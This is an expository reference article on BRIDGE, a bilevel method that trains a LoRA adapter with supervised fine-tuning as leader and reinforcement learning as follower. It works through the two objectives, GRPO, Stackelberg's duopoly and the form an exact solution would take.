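# Bilevel optimisation for combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning of language models

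## What do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each do to a language model?

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it further, using two methods for reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked answers written by a person or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually run SFT before RL.

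Bilevel optimisation can combine SFT and RL more tightly. A bilevel problem is an optimisation problem with another optimisation problem as its constraint. The outer problem is called the leader and the inner problem the follower. The follower is solved for given values of the leader's variables, and the leader's objective depends on that solution. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents BRIDGE, a method built on this idea, with SFT as the leader and RL as the follower. The possible benefit of this arrangement depends on what each objective does by itself.

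### The model as a policy

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt $x$ it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $z = (z_1, \dots, z_T)$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi_\theta(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $z_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. RL researchers call this distribution over answers a policy. Training changes $\theta$, and because the probabilities of all answers sum to one, raising the probability of some answers lowers that of others.

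### The supervised objective

For a reasoning task, each training example holds a question $x$, a final answer $y$ and an expert trace $r$, which is a written-out chain of reasoning leading to $y$. SFT maximises

$$J_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,r,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r, y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. In words, this is the mean log-probability that the model gives to the expert's text. (Many papers put a minus sign in front and minimise it as a loss.) The logarithm turns the product above into a sum, so every token of the trace contributes its own term. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, call this dense supervision and give it as the reason why SFT often needs few examples. A trace of a thousand tokens supplies a thousand small corrections, and the model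 need not have solved the problem to receive them.

SFT trains the model to predict each token from the expert's preceding tokens. In use, the model continues from its own tokens, including any mistakes, and can end up with a partial solution unlike anything in the training data. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, note that the older technique of behaviour cloning has the same weakness, and that the errors can compound. The SFT objective also doesn't measure correctness, so a correct solution that differs from the expert's gets no credit.

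### The reinforcement learning objective

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the question and the final answer but no trace. The model samples its own reasoning $\hat r$ and answer $\hat y$, an attempt known as a rollout, and a program checks $\hat y$ against $y$. Training then maximises

$$J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[R(\hat y, y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

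The outer average runs over the questions in the dataset and the inner one over the model's rollouts. In the simplest case the reward $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which makes the first term the model's accuracy. The second term charges the model for straying from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a fixed model that is usually the one RL started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance:

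$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If each of the trained model's answers were ten times as likely as under the reference, the divergence would be about 2.3, and the penalty would reduce the reward by $2.3\beta$. Jiang and colleagues describe the penalty as mainly a safeguard for stability. Its strength, $\beta$, varies widely in practice. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets it to 0.04, Chen and colleagues use 0.0001, and some recent recipes drop the penalty.

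Because the inner average in $J_{\mathrm{RL}}$ runs over text that the model itself produces, and the checker is a program with no useful derivative, one cannot simply differentiate the reward. Policy-gradient methods rely on an identity instead:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\hat r, \hat y \mid x)\big]$$

So RL samples answers, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. The SFT gradient also contains $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Shao and colleagues use this to write both methods as one formula with two settings, the source of the text and the weight it gets. SFT takes text from a dataset and weights all of it equally, whereas RL takes text from the model and weights it by reward.

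Jiang and colleagues write SFT as RL with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta$ for reproducing the expert trace exactly and zero for anything else. In this formulation, the reward is larger when the model assigns the trace a lower probability, which is a reason to expect unfamiliar expert text to change a model substantially.

### How GRPO turns rollouts into a gradient

*DeepSeekMath* is also the origin of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the RL algorithm behind most of the work on combining SFT with RLVR. For each question it draws a group of $G$ rollouts, scores them $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and gives each one an advantage:

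$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight rollouts is correct, it has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure has about −0.38. Every token in a rollout shares that rollout's advantage, so the correct first half of a failed solution becomes less likely along with the error that follows. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set ratio in one round, and the KL penalty is included directly in the objective. PPO, an earlier algorithm, uses a second network to estimate the model's expected reward on a question. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory the second network would need.

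Now suppose that all eight rollouts fail. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes no gradient except from the KL term, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. The same happens when all eight succeed, but then the model has little left to learn from the question. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of questions on which the model almost never succeeds the dead zone. If the model's success rate on a question is $p$, all $G$ rollouts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes. At $p = 1\%$, this happens in 92% of groups of eight and 53% of groups of sixty-four. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two GRPO variants over many checkpoints and found that the one with more all-fail questions tended to perform worse. This correlation is consistent with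 all-fail groups providing no gradient from the reward, but a model that is weaker for any reason will also fail more questions.

### One question, three solutions

For the question "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100?", the expert trace groups the numbers into fifty pairs that each make 101. Another correct trace applies the formula $n(n+1)/2$. A wrong trace misstates the formula as $n(n-1)/2$ and gets 4,950.

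The table shows one training step on an invented model that can write only these three solutions. The model has one adjustable score for each solution, and a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) converts the scores into probabilities. The steps follow the exact gradients with a step size of one, and $\beta$ is zero.

| Solution | Before | After an SFT step | After an RL step | After a step on $J_{\mathrm{RL}} + J_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ |
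|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert trace (pairs) | 10% | 30% | 10% | 31% |
| Other correct trace (formula) | 50% | 37% | 59% | 44% |
| Wrong trace | 40% | 33% | 31% | 25% |

SFT raises the probability of the expert trace and lowers that of everything else, including the correct formula. RL lowers the probability of the wrong trace, and nearly all of the freed probability goes to the correct solution that was already common. The expert trace gains a tenth of a percentage point, since the model seldom samples it. In a real network the solutions share weights and tokens, so making one more likely can also make similar ones more likely. SFT still favours a particular text, while RL favours whatever works among the texts that the model already writes.

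### In sequence, or as a sum

Two-stage training runs SFT first, to make successes common enough for RL to find them, and then RL. If SFT lifts a question's success rate from 1% to 20%, the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail drops from 92% to 17%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes one of the first widely used reasoning models, reports using this sequence twice: SFT on a few thousand conversational reasoning examples, then RL, then SFT on a larger filtered set, then RL again. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, report the mainstream view that SFT supplies basic reasoning behaviours and RL refines them. During RL, however, the procedure does not use the expert traces, even if it stalls on a hard question for which the dataset holds a complete solution.

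The obvious fix is single-stage training, which uses both signals throughout one run. Its simplest form is a weighted sum:

$$J_{\mathrm{hyb}}(\theta) = J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) + \mu\,J_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta), \qquad \mu \ge 0$$

At $\mu = 0$ this is pure RL, and at very large $\mu$ it is nearly equivalent to SFT. Developers fix $\mu$ by hand, reduce it on a schedule, or adjust it during training according to a statistic such as the model's entropy (how spread out its predictions are). The value of $\mu$ is hard to interpret because the two terms have different scales. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, while the log-probability of a long trace can be minus several hundred unless averaged over tokens.

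A worse difficulty is that a single $\mu$ applies to helpful and harmful supervised updates alike. Write $g_{\mathrm{RL}}$ and $g_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ for the two gradients. A small step of size $\eta$ on the sum changes the RL objective by approximately

$$\eta\left(\|g_{\mathrm{RL}}\|^2 + \mu\, g_{\mathrm{RL}}\cdot g_{\mathrm{SFT}}\right)$$

Imitation speeds RL up when the dot product of the two gradients is positive, meaning they point in broadly the same direction, and slows it down when the dot product is negative. In the negative case, a large enough $\mu$ reverses RL's progress.

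This can happen even when the expert trace is correct. Suppose the invented model starts at 2% for the pairs, 90% for the formula and 8% for the wrong trace, so it already answers correctly 92% of the time. One SFT step of the same size leaves it at 11%, 74% and 15%, and accuracy falls to 85%. The step takes the most probability from the most common solution, which here is a correct one, and part of that probability goes to the wrong trace. In this case, a small step on the sum lowers accuracy if $\mu$ is above about 0.18. With enough further SFT the model would settle on the expert's method and recover, but RL could have reached the same accuracy directly. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in a preliminary run on mathematics problems, where training on the plain sum produced less reward than RL alone.

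### The case for a closer connection

A model learns quickly from SFT, but only from what its training examples show. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, demonstrated this with a small model and an artificial arithmetic with scrambled digit labels. Some problems asked for the result of a chain of operations and others for an unknown starting number. The SFT traces taught each version of the model to work forwards, to work backwards, or to do either at random. RL then trained each version on longer problems than any in the traces. Models that had learned only one method got better at the problems it suited and stayed poor at the others. Models that had learned both soon chose the right method for each problem and solved nearly all of them.

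So RL can train a model to solve harder problems than those in its examples, though in these experiments it never produced a method that the traces lacked. Knowing exactly what the traces contained required a synthetic task and a model that is tiny by current standards.

The popular slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" seems to overstate the contrast. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects that the studies behind it trained without long reasoning traces or stopped SFT early. Hou and colleagues found that SFT generalised to new kinds of task about as well as RL when it trained on as many rollouts. Their best data mixture did better than RL, but most of its text came from a model already trained with RL, so the result can't be credited to SFT alone. SFT still depends heavily on which traces it trains on, and traces close to what the model would write itself often work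 better than those from a stronger model.

RL's weakness is that it relies on the model to find correct answers by sampling. In a controlled run, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) found that reward improved a problem's solve rate only after the model had sampled a success on it. The paper also found that, across twenty released models, RL mostly helped them finish within the token limit and get answers right more reliably. It rarely enabled them to solve problems on which the starting model had failed at every attempt. All twenty had started from models that could already reason at length, so RL may have had less to add than it would with other starting models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which RL widened the range of solvable problems only when SFT had first taught the component skills. *Bridging SFT and RL* (2026) describes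 a statistical trade-off between SFT, which is biased towards the text it fits, and RL, whose gradients have high variance.

It is less clear whether the two methods oppose each other inside a real model. In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared the weight changes in two publicly released versions of one model, one trained with SFT and the other with RLVR. SFT had moved the weights much further, and a little under half of the individual weights had moved in opposite directions in the two versions. They interpret this as severe interference, but two unrelated updates would also move about half of the weights in opposite directions, so the finding is better evidence that the updates are largely unrelated than that they conflict.

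*Sparse but Critical* (2026) found a similar difference in the models' outputs. RLVR changed the predictions at a few positions and mostly chose among tokens the original model already ranked highly, while SFT changed the rankings widely. If most supervised updates neither raise nor lower the reward, it would help to select the ones that raise it, which a fixed $\mu$ cannot do.

A bilevel method tries to, and it needs something for the leader to adjust separately from the follower's weights. BRIDGE uses an adapter of the kind introduced in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. Instead of changing a weight matrix $W_0$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices:

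$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{k\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times d},\quad r \ll \min(k,d)$$

(Here $r$ is the rank of the adapter and is unrelated to expert traces.) For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that $B$ usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes $B$, and that $BA$ can be added to $W_0$ after training so the model runs with no extra computation. Ordinary LoRA training keeps $W_0$ frozen. BRIDGE trains the model's own weights $\theta$ as well as the adapter's weights $w$, which belong to the leader.

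## What does it mean for supervised fine-tuning to lead and reinforcement learning to follow?

A bilevel problem has two sets of variables, $x$ and $y$, and two objectives, $f$ and $g$:

$$\min_{x,\,y}\; f(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y \in S(x) = \arg\min_{y'}\, g(x,y')$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are generic variables, unrelated to the questions and answers in the training data. The leader chooses $x$ to make $f$ small, and the follower chooses $y$ to make $g$ small. For each $x$, the set $S(x)$ contains the follower's best responses, which are the values of $y$ that minimise $g$. Only these values are allowed, even if another $y$ would make $f$ smaller. As Shen, Xiao and Chen explain in *On Penalty-based Bilevel Gradient Descent Method* (2023), the difficulty comes from $S(x)$, which couples the two levels. Changing $x$ affects $f$ directly and also shifts $y$, and there is rarely a formula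 for that shift.

### Stackelberg's two firms

The idea of a leader and a follower comes from economics. In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot modelled two firms that make the same product and each choose how much to produce, with the price falling as total output rises. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg changed one assumption by letting one firm, the leader, know how the other will react. Salas (2025) solves both models algebraically in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, and a numerical case shows the difference.

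Suppose the firms produce $q_1$ and $q_2$ units, and each unit sells for $12 - q_1 - q_2$ more than it costs to make. Firm 2's best response to $q_1$ is then $(12 - q_1)/2$. In Cournot's model, each firm responds to the other in this way, so each produces 4 units and earns a profit of 16. In Stackelberg's model, firm 1 substitutes firm 2's best response into its own profit, which becomes $q_1(12 - q_1)/2$, so it produces 6 units. Firm 2 responds with 3 units. Firm 1, the leader, earns 18, and firm 2, the follower, earns 9.

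If firm 2's output were fixed at 3, firm 1 could earn more by producing 4.5 units instead of 6. But firm 2 would respond to that cut by producing 3.75, and firm 1's profit would fall to about 16.9. The leader, firm 1, has an advantage because it accounts for this reaction when choosing its output. The follower, firm 2, does as well as it can given that choice, but earns much less than in Cournot's model.

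*A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) describes the usual setting, in which the leader knows the follower's whole problem while the follower only observes the leader's decision and reacts. In one of its examples, a government designs a payment for farmers who keep their fertiliser use within a certain range. Before choosing a payment, the government has to work out how farmers would respond to each possible one. Salas points out that a bilevel problem can also be the leader's problem alone rather than a game, with the lower level modelling how something reacts. This interpretation suits machine learning, where both levels are usually training procedures.

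### Bilevel problems in machine learning

A common example is the choice of hyperparameters, which are settings that developers fix before training starts. Ridge regression fits a linear model while penalising large weights, and the strength of the penalty, $x$, is a hyperparameter. For each $x$, the follower fits the weights $y$ to the training data, and the leader compares the fitted models by their error on separate validation data. If the leader used the training error instead, it could always choose a penalty of zero, because a penalty never improves the fit to the training data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this risk of overfitting as the reason for using different data at the two levels.

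*Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, 2018) showed that meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly, has the same form. The leader's variables are shared by all the tasks, such as the early layers of a neural network, and the follower's are the weights specific to each task. Hyperparameter search aims to find good follower weights, whereas meta-learning aims to find good shared variables. BRIDGE needs both the leader's and the follower's variables to be good, since the trained model consists of the adapter and the model's own weights.

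Leader–follower methods also exist for training language models on human preferences. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one called STA-RLHF, in which the language model is the leader and the follower is a reward model, a second network that scores answers.

Exact solutions are rare in all these applications. Pujara and Sinha note that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. The definition of $S(x)$ also requires the follower to reach a global optimum. According to *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025), accepting a local optimum at the lower level will generally change the answer to the whole problem. Training a large neural network does not guarantee a global optimum, so a practical bilevel method for language models can only approximate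 the original problem.

### When the follower has several best responses

The bilevel problem is incomplete if several values of $y$ are equally good for the follower but not for the leader. In a small example from Salas, the leader minimises $|x| + y$, and the follower minimises $-xy$ with $y$ between 0 and 1. The follower's best response is $y = 0$ if $x$ is negative and $y = 1$ if $x$ is positive. At $x = 0$, every $y$ is equally good for the follower, so the leader's cost could be anything from 0 to 1.

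Under the optimistic convention, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the leader's best choice in the example is $x = 0$, with a loss of 0. Under the pessimistic convention, the follower breaks ties against the leader, so $x = 0$ gives a loss of 1. The loss is close to 0 for slightly negative $x$ and keeps falling as $x$ approaches 0 from below, so no best choice exists.

*Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025) reports that game theorists more often use the pessimistic convention, while optimisation researchers have preferred the optimistic one because it is easier to handle. Pujara and Sinha explain that the pessimistic version effectively adds a third level, which searches among the follower's best responses for the one that is worst for the leader.

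Ties matter for RL because a correctness reward is the same for every correct solution. In the earlier example with three possible solutions, suppose that $\beta = 0$, so there is no KL penalty. Any policy that never writes the wrong trace then earns the full reward, whether it always uses the expert's pairs, always uses the formula, or mixes the two. These policies differ greatly on the SFT objective, because the log-probability of the expert trace is zero, its maximum, if the model always writes that trace, and falls without limit as the trace becomes rarer. The optimistic convention would select the policy that always writes the expert trace, and the pessimistic convention would select a policy that never does.

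Actual RL training ends at whichever solution the algorithm reaches from its starting point, so it follows neither convention. In the earlier example, most of the gain went to the formula because it was already common. Franceschi and colleagues make the general point that the inner training may converge to a best response other than the one that is best for the leader. With a positive $\beta$, the KL penalty removes the tie between policies, provided the model can represent any distribution over answers. Many settings of the weights may still produce the same policy, but they all give the expert traces the same probability, so the choice among them makes no difference to SFT.

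### The SFT–RL problem

BRIDGE's formulation has the general form above, except that it maximises both objectives:

$$\max_{w}\; J_{\mathrm{SFT}}(w, \theta^*(w)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\max_{\theta}\, J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta, w)$$

The policy $\pi_{\theta+w}$ is the model with the adapter $w$ added to its own weights $\theta$. Both objectives therefore score the same combined model. Chen and colleagues write $\theta^*(w)$ as if there were only one best response, so they do not choose between the optimistic and pessimistic conventions at this point.

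SFT, the leader, trains only the adapter. It maximises the log-probability of the expert traces, measured after RL has adjusted the model's own weights $\theta$ to suit that adapter. RL, the follower, holds the adapter fixed and trains $\theta$ to maximise the reward minus the KL penalty.

Evaluating a single adapter exactly would require attaching it to the model, running RL until the objective could not increase further, and measuring the probability the model then assigns to the expert traces. Finding the best adapter would require a full RL run for every candidate. That would take far too much compute, so BRIDGE solves a relaxed version of the problem.

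The weighted sum from the previous section, $J_{\mathrm{RL}} + \mu J_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, has no such order of priority. At its maximum the two gradients cancel, $g_{\mathrm{RL}} = -\mu\, g_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, so unless both are zero, a small change to the weights could still increase the RL objective. That change would lower the weighted SFT term by at least as much. In the bilevel problem, the gradient of $J_{\mathrm{RL}}$ with respect to $\theta$ must itself be zero, and a $\theta$ that is worse for RL is not accepted in exchange for better imitation.

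If the two firms maximised the sum of their profits, they would together produce 6 units and earn 36, compared with 27 in Stackelberg's model. They could split this equally, each producing 3 units and earning 18. But if firm 1 produces 3 units, firm 2's best response is to produce 4.5 and earn 20.25, so the bilevel problem rules out the equal split even though it maximises their combined profit.

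In two-stage training, SFT first adjusts the weights to make the expert traces as probable as possible, without accounting for how RL will later change the same weights. If RL undoes much of what SFT achieved, the SFT objective does not reflect this, because it was last evaluated before RL began. Chen and colleagues describe this as a one-way flow of information from SFT to RL. In their formulation, the result of RL also affects the choice of adapter.

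### Why the leader needs its own variable

One could try to write a bilevel problem with a single set of weights, so that both levels choose $\theta$. Shen and colleagues have a small example of this kind:

$$\min_y\, \sin^2\!\left(y - \tfrac{2\pi}{3}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y \in \arg\min_{y'}\,\left({y'}^2 + 2\sin^2 y'\right)$$

The lower-level problem has exactly one solution, $y = 0$, where the upper-level objective is 0.75. The upper-level objective would be zero at $y = 2\pi/3$, but the leader has no variable of its own and can only choose among the follower's best responses. With the same setup for language models, SFT would only break ties between policies that are equally good for RL.

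The leader can instead choose where the follower starts, as in model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). MAML searches for initial weights from which one or a few gradient steps on a new task give good results. For a task with loss $L_i$, a single step produces the adapted weights $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. MAML chooses $\theta$ to minimise the total loss after this step, $\sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$, over many tasks.

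In the second version of their paper, Chen and colleagues remark that without a separate adapter their formulation would collapse into a setup of this kind. It would amount to maximising

$$J_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big(\theta + \alpha \nabla J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta)\big) \;\approx\; J_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) + \alpha\, g_{\mathrm{SFT}} \cdot g_{\mathrm{RL}}$$

where the approximation holds for a small step size. Because of the second term, the dot product of the two gradients, the scheme would favour weights at which a step of RL also makes the expert traces more probable.

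However, the RL step in this scheme is only a trial. Each iteration computes the step, evaluates the SFT objective at the new position, and then updates $\theta$ from its old position. The gain in reward is not kept, which is what Chen and colleagues mean when they write that RL learning would be disabled. A developer could run RL afterwards, as MAML's users adapt the model to a new task, but that would be two-stage training again with a better-chosen starting point. With separate variables, the RL updates accumulate in $\theta$ while the leader continues to adjust $w$.

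Giving the leader a separate variable doesn't guarantee that it has any influence. In MAML, the starting point matters because the inner training is short. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) observes that the adapted weights depend less on the starting point as the number of inner steps grows. It therefore adds a term that penalises the distance between the adapted weights and the leader's values.

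BRIDGE faces a similar risk, because $\theta$ includes every weight that the adapter modifies, so RL could in principle cancel any adapter by making the opposite change to $\theta$. The KL penalty does not prevent this, since it pulls the policy towards a fixed reference that the leader does not set. This possibility determines what an exact solution would look like.

### Helping RL, or surviving it?

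Chen and colleagues describe the leader as a teacher that learns to guide RL, and list guaranteed gains in RL performance among the design's advantages. *Learning Useful Supervision for Reinforcement Learning in Reasoning Models*, another paper on BRIDGE, likewise describes SFT as learning to transfer the knowledge that improves reward. The stated problem does not quite match these descriptions, because its upper-level objective contains only the log-probability of the expert traces and no reward.

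Suppose RL reaches 80% accuracy with one adapter and 75% with another, and the expert traces have an average log-probability of −60 with the first and −50 with the second. The leader in the stated problem chooses the second adapter because it gives the traces a higher log-probability, whereas a leader that maximised RL accuracy would choose the first. The constraint allows this because it only requires $\theta$ to be the best response to the chosen adapter. It doesn't compare the result with what RL would have achieved using a different adapter or none. Stackelberg's follower also made its best response, and its profit still fell from 16 to 9.

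Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues describe the leader's problem in a way that fits the formula better, as finding an adapter with which the RL-trained model also does well on the supervised data. Doing well on that data and earning reward can go together, since a model that gives more probability to correct expert solutions may also find more correct answers by sampling. The two aims can also conflict, as when SFT on the pairs method lowered the accuracy of a model that already used the formula well.

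The direct way to make supervision increase reward is to put reward in the upper-level objective, as some other bilevel methods do. In BRIDGE's relaxed algorithm, reward enters the adapter's update through the penalty that enforces the constraint rather than through the upper-level objective.

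## What would an exact solution look like?

Finding the exact solution would take far too much compute, but its form follows from the definitions. The derivation and numerical examples below are this reference's own, and they build on standard results from the sources named. The derivation shows that if RL fully optimises the model's weights, the adapter has no effect on which policies are best. SFT can then only break ties between policies that are equally good for RL.

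### Why the follower can cancel any adapter

Write $\phi = \theta + w$ for the weights of the combined model, which both objectives score. (Here $w$ stands for the adapter's matrix product $BA$.) The follower can give $\theta$ any value, so it can also give $\phi$ any value, whatever the adapter contributes:

$$\max_{\theta} J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta, w) \;=\; \max_{\theta} J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta + w) \;=\; \max_{\phi} J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\phi)$$

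The last expression does not contain $w$. For any adapter $w$, the follower reaches a best set of combined weights $\phi^*$ by choosing $\theta = \phi^* - w$.

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, to which an adapter adds $w$. The RL objective is highest when $\theta + w = 5$, and the SFT objective is highest when $\theta + w = 8$. The follower's optimum is $\theta = 3$ when $w = 2$, and $\theta = -15$ when $w = 20$. The sum is 5 for every $w$, so no adapter brings the model closer to 8.

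The argument assumes that $\theta$ includes every weight the adapter modifies, that nothing limits or penalises the size of $\theta$, and that the follower reaches a global maximum. It also assumes that the reward, the training questions and the reference policy do not depend on $w$. BRIDGE's stated problem fits these assumptions. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would break the argument because it would penalise the follower for cancelling a large adapter.

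In Stackelberg's model, by contrast, firm 1's profit depends on its own output as well as on total output, and firm 2 cannot cancel firm 1's output.

Changing the adapter $w$ shifts the landscape on which RL trains $\theta$, but each peak keeps its height and still corresponds to the same policy. Chen and colleagues justify the adapter partly on the ground that changing $w$ "reshapes the loss landscape". The shift matters to a follower that takes a few steps from its current $\theta$, but not to one that always reaches the highest peak. In the previous section's example, RL reached 80% accuracy with one adapter and 75% with another. If RL maximised only accuracy, exact solutions would be equally accurate with either adapter, so the gap would have to come from incomplete training.

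### A problem with one variable

Since $w$ drops out, the exact problem becomes

$$\max_{\phi}\; J_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi \in \arg\max_{\phi'}\, J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\phi')$$

if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. This is the problem with a single set of weights that the separate adapter was supposed to avoid.

Optimisation researchers call the convex version of this problem a simple bilevel problem. *Simple Bilevel Programming and Extensions, Part-1* (2019) explains that it is called "simple" because it has one decision variable instead of two. *Near-Optimal Convex Simple Bilevel Optimization with a Bisection Method* (2024) assumes that the lower level has several solutions, since otherwise it alone determines the answer. One application is lexicographic optimisation, which ranks options by one criterion and uses another only to break ties, as a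 dictionary orders words by first letter, then by second.

Even simple bilevel problems can be very hard. In *Functionally Constrained Algorithm Solves Convex Simple Bilevel Problems*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a broad class of methods that use only gradients. For any such method and any number of steps, they constructed a smooth convex problem on which the upper-level objective stays at its starting value throughout those steps, even though the solution is at most a distance of 1 from the starting point and the objective there differs by at least 1/48. These are worst cases, and some methods succeed under extra assumptions about how fast the lower-level objective worsens away from its solutions.

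Most algorithms therefore aim for what Zhang and colleagues call a weak solution, which is nearly optimal at the lower level and at most slightly worse than the exact solution at the upper level. It may also be much better at the upper level, because a slightly worse lower-level result can allow a large upper-level gain. For language models, this gap between exact and nearly exact solutions is large.

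### With a KL penalty, there are no ties to break

Consider an idealised policy that can represent any distribution over answers, so that RL can optimise each question separately. Write $z$ for a whole answer and $R(z)$ for its reward. With $\beta > 0$, the best policy has a known formula:

$$\pi^*(z \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x)\, e^{R(z)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{z} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x)\, e^{R(z)/\beta}$$

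The exact solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one.

To see why this policy is best, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $R(z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Substituting this into the RL objective, as *Retaining by Doing* (2025) does, leaves

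$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximiser. *EXACT* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the strict concavity of the objective.

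In the earlier example with three solutions, the expert's pairs and the formula each earn a reward of 1 and the wrong solution earns 0. If the reference policy makes all three equally likely and $\beta = 0.5$, the factors are $e^2$, $e^2$ and 1, or about 7.39, 7.39 and 1. Dividing each factor by their sum gives probabilities of 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063.

The adapter cannot change these numbers. The best combined softmax scores are 2, 2 and 0. If the adapter adds 5 to the first score, that of the pairs, the follower's own scores become −3, 2 and 0, and the totals are still 2, 2 and 0. The log-probability of the expert trace is therefore −0.76 with every adapter, so the leader has nothing to optimise.

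The formula also limits how much RL can help imitation. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, however good the reasoning, so correct answers keep the proportions they had under the reference policy. If the reference policy solves a question with probability $p$, then $\pi^*$ makes each correct answer at most $1/p$ times as likely as before. At $p = 1\%$, the log-probability of a correct expert trace rises by at most 4.6, so a trace that starts at −60 ends no higher than about −55.

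With a very small $\beta$, the best policy is still unique, but other policies can score almost as well. At BRIDGE's setting of 0.0001, the best policy in the example splits its probability equally between the two correct solutions and almost never writes the wrong one. A policy that always wrote the pairs would score only about 0.00007 lower on the RL objective, a difference too small to detect from noisy rollouts. Such a policy is nearly optimal for RL and far better for SFT, so it is a weak solution in the sense of Zhang and colleagues. Ordinary training on a weighted sum could also reach it, without an adapter.

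### Without the penalty, SFT can break ties

When $\beta = 0$, the optimistic convention selects the policy that always writes the expert's pairs, as in the previous section. If the dataset holds several correct traces for a question, this policy reproduces them in the same proportions as the dataset. A softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so a real model could only approach such a policy.

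But SFT alone would find the same policy. An idealised model trained to maximise the log-probability of the expert traces also reproduces their proportions. On questions where all the traces are correct, this earns the full reward, so the RL constraint changes nothing. The constraint matters on questions with no trace or a wrong one, and in real networks that cannot fit every trace at once.

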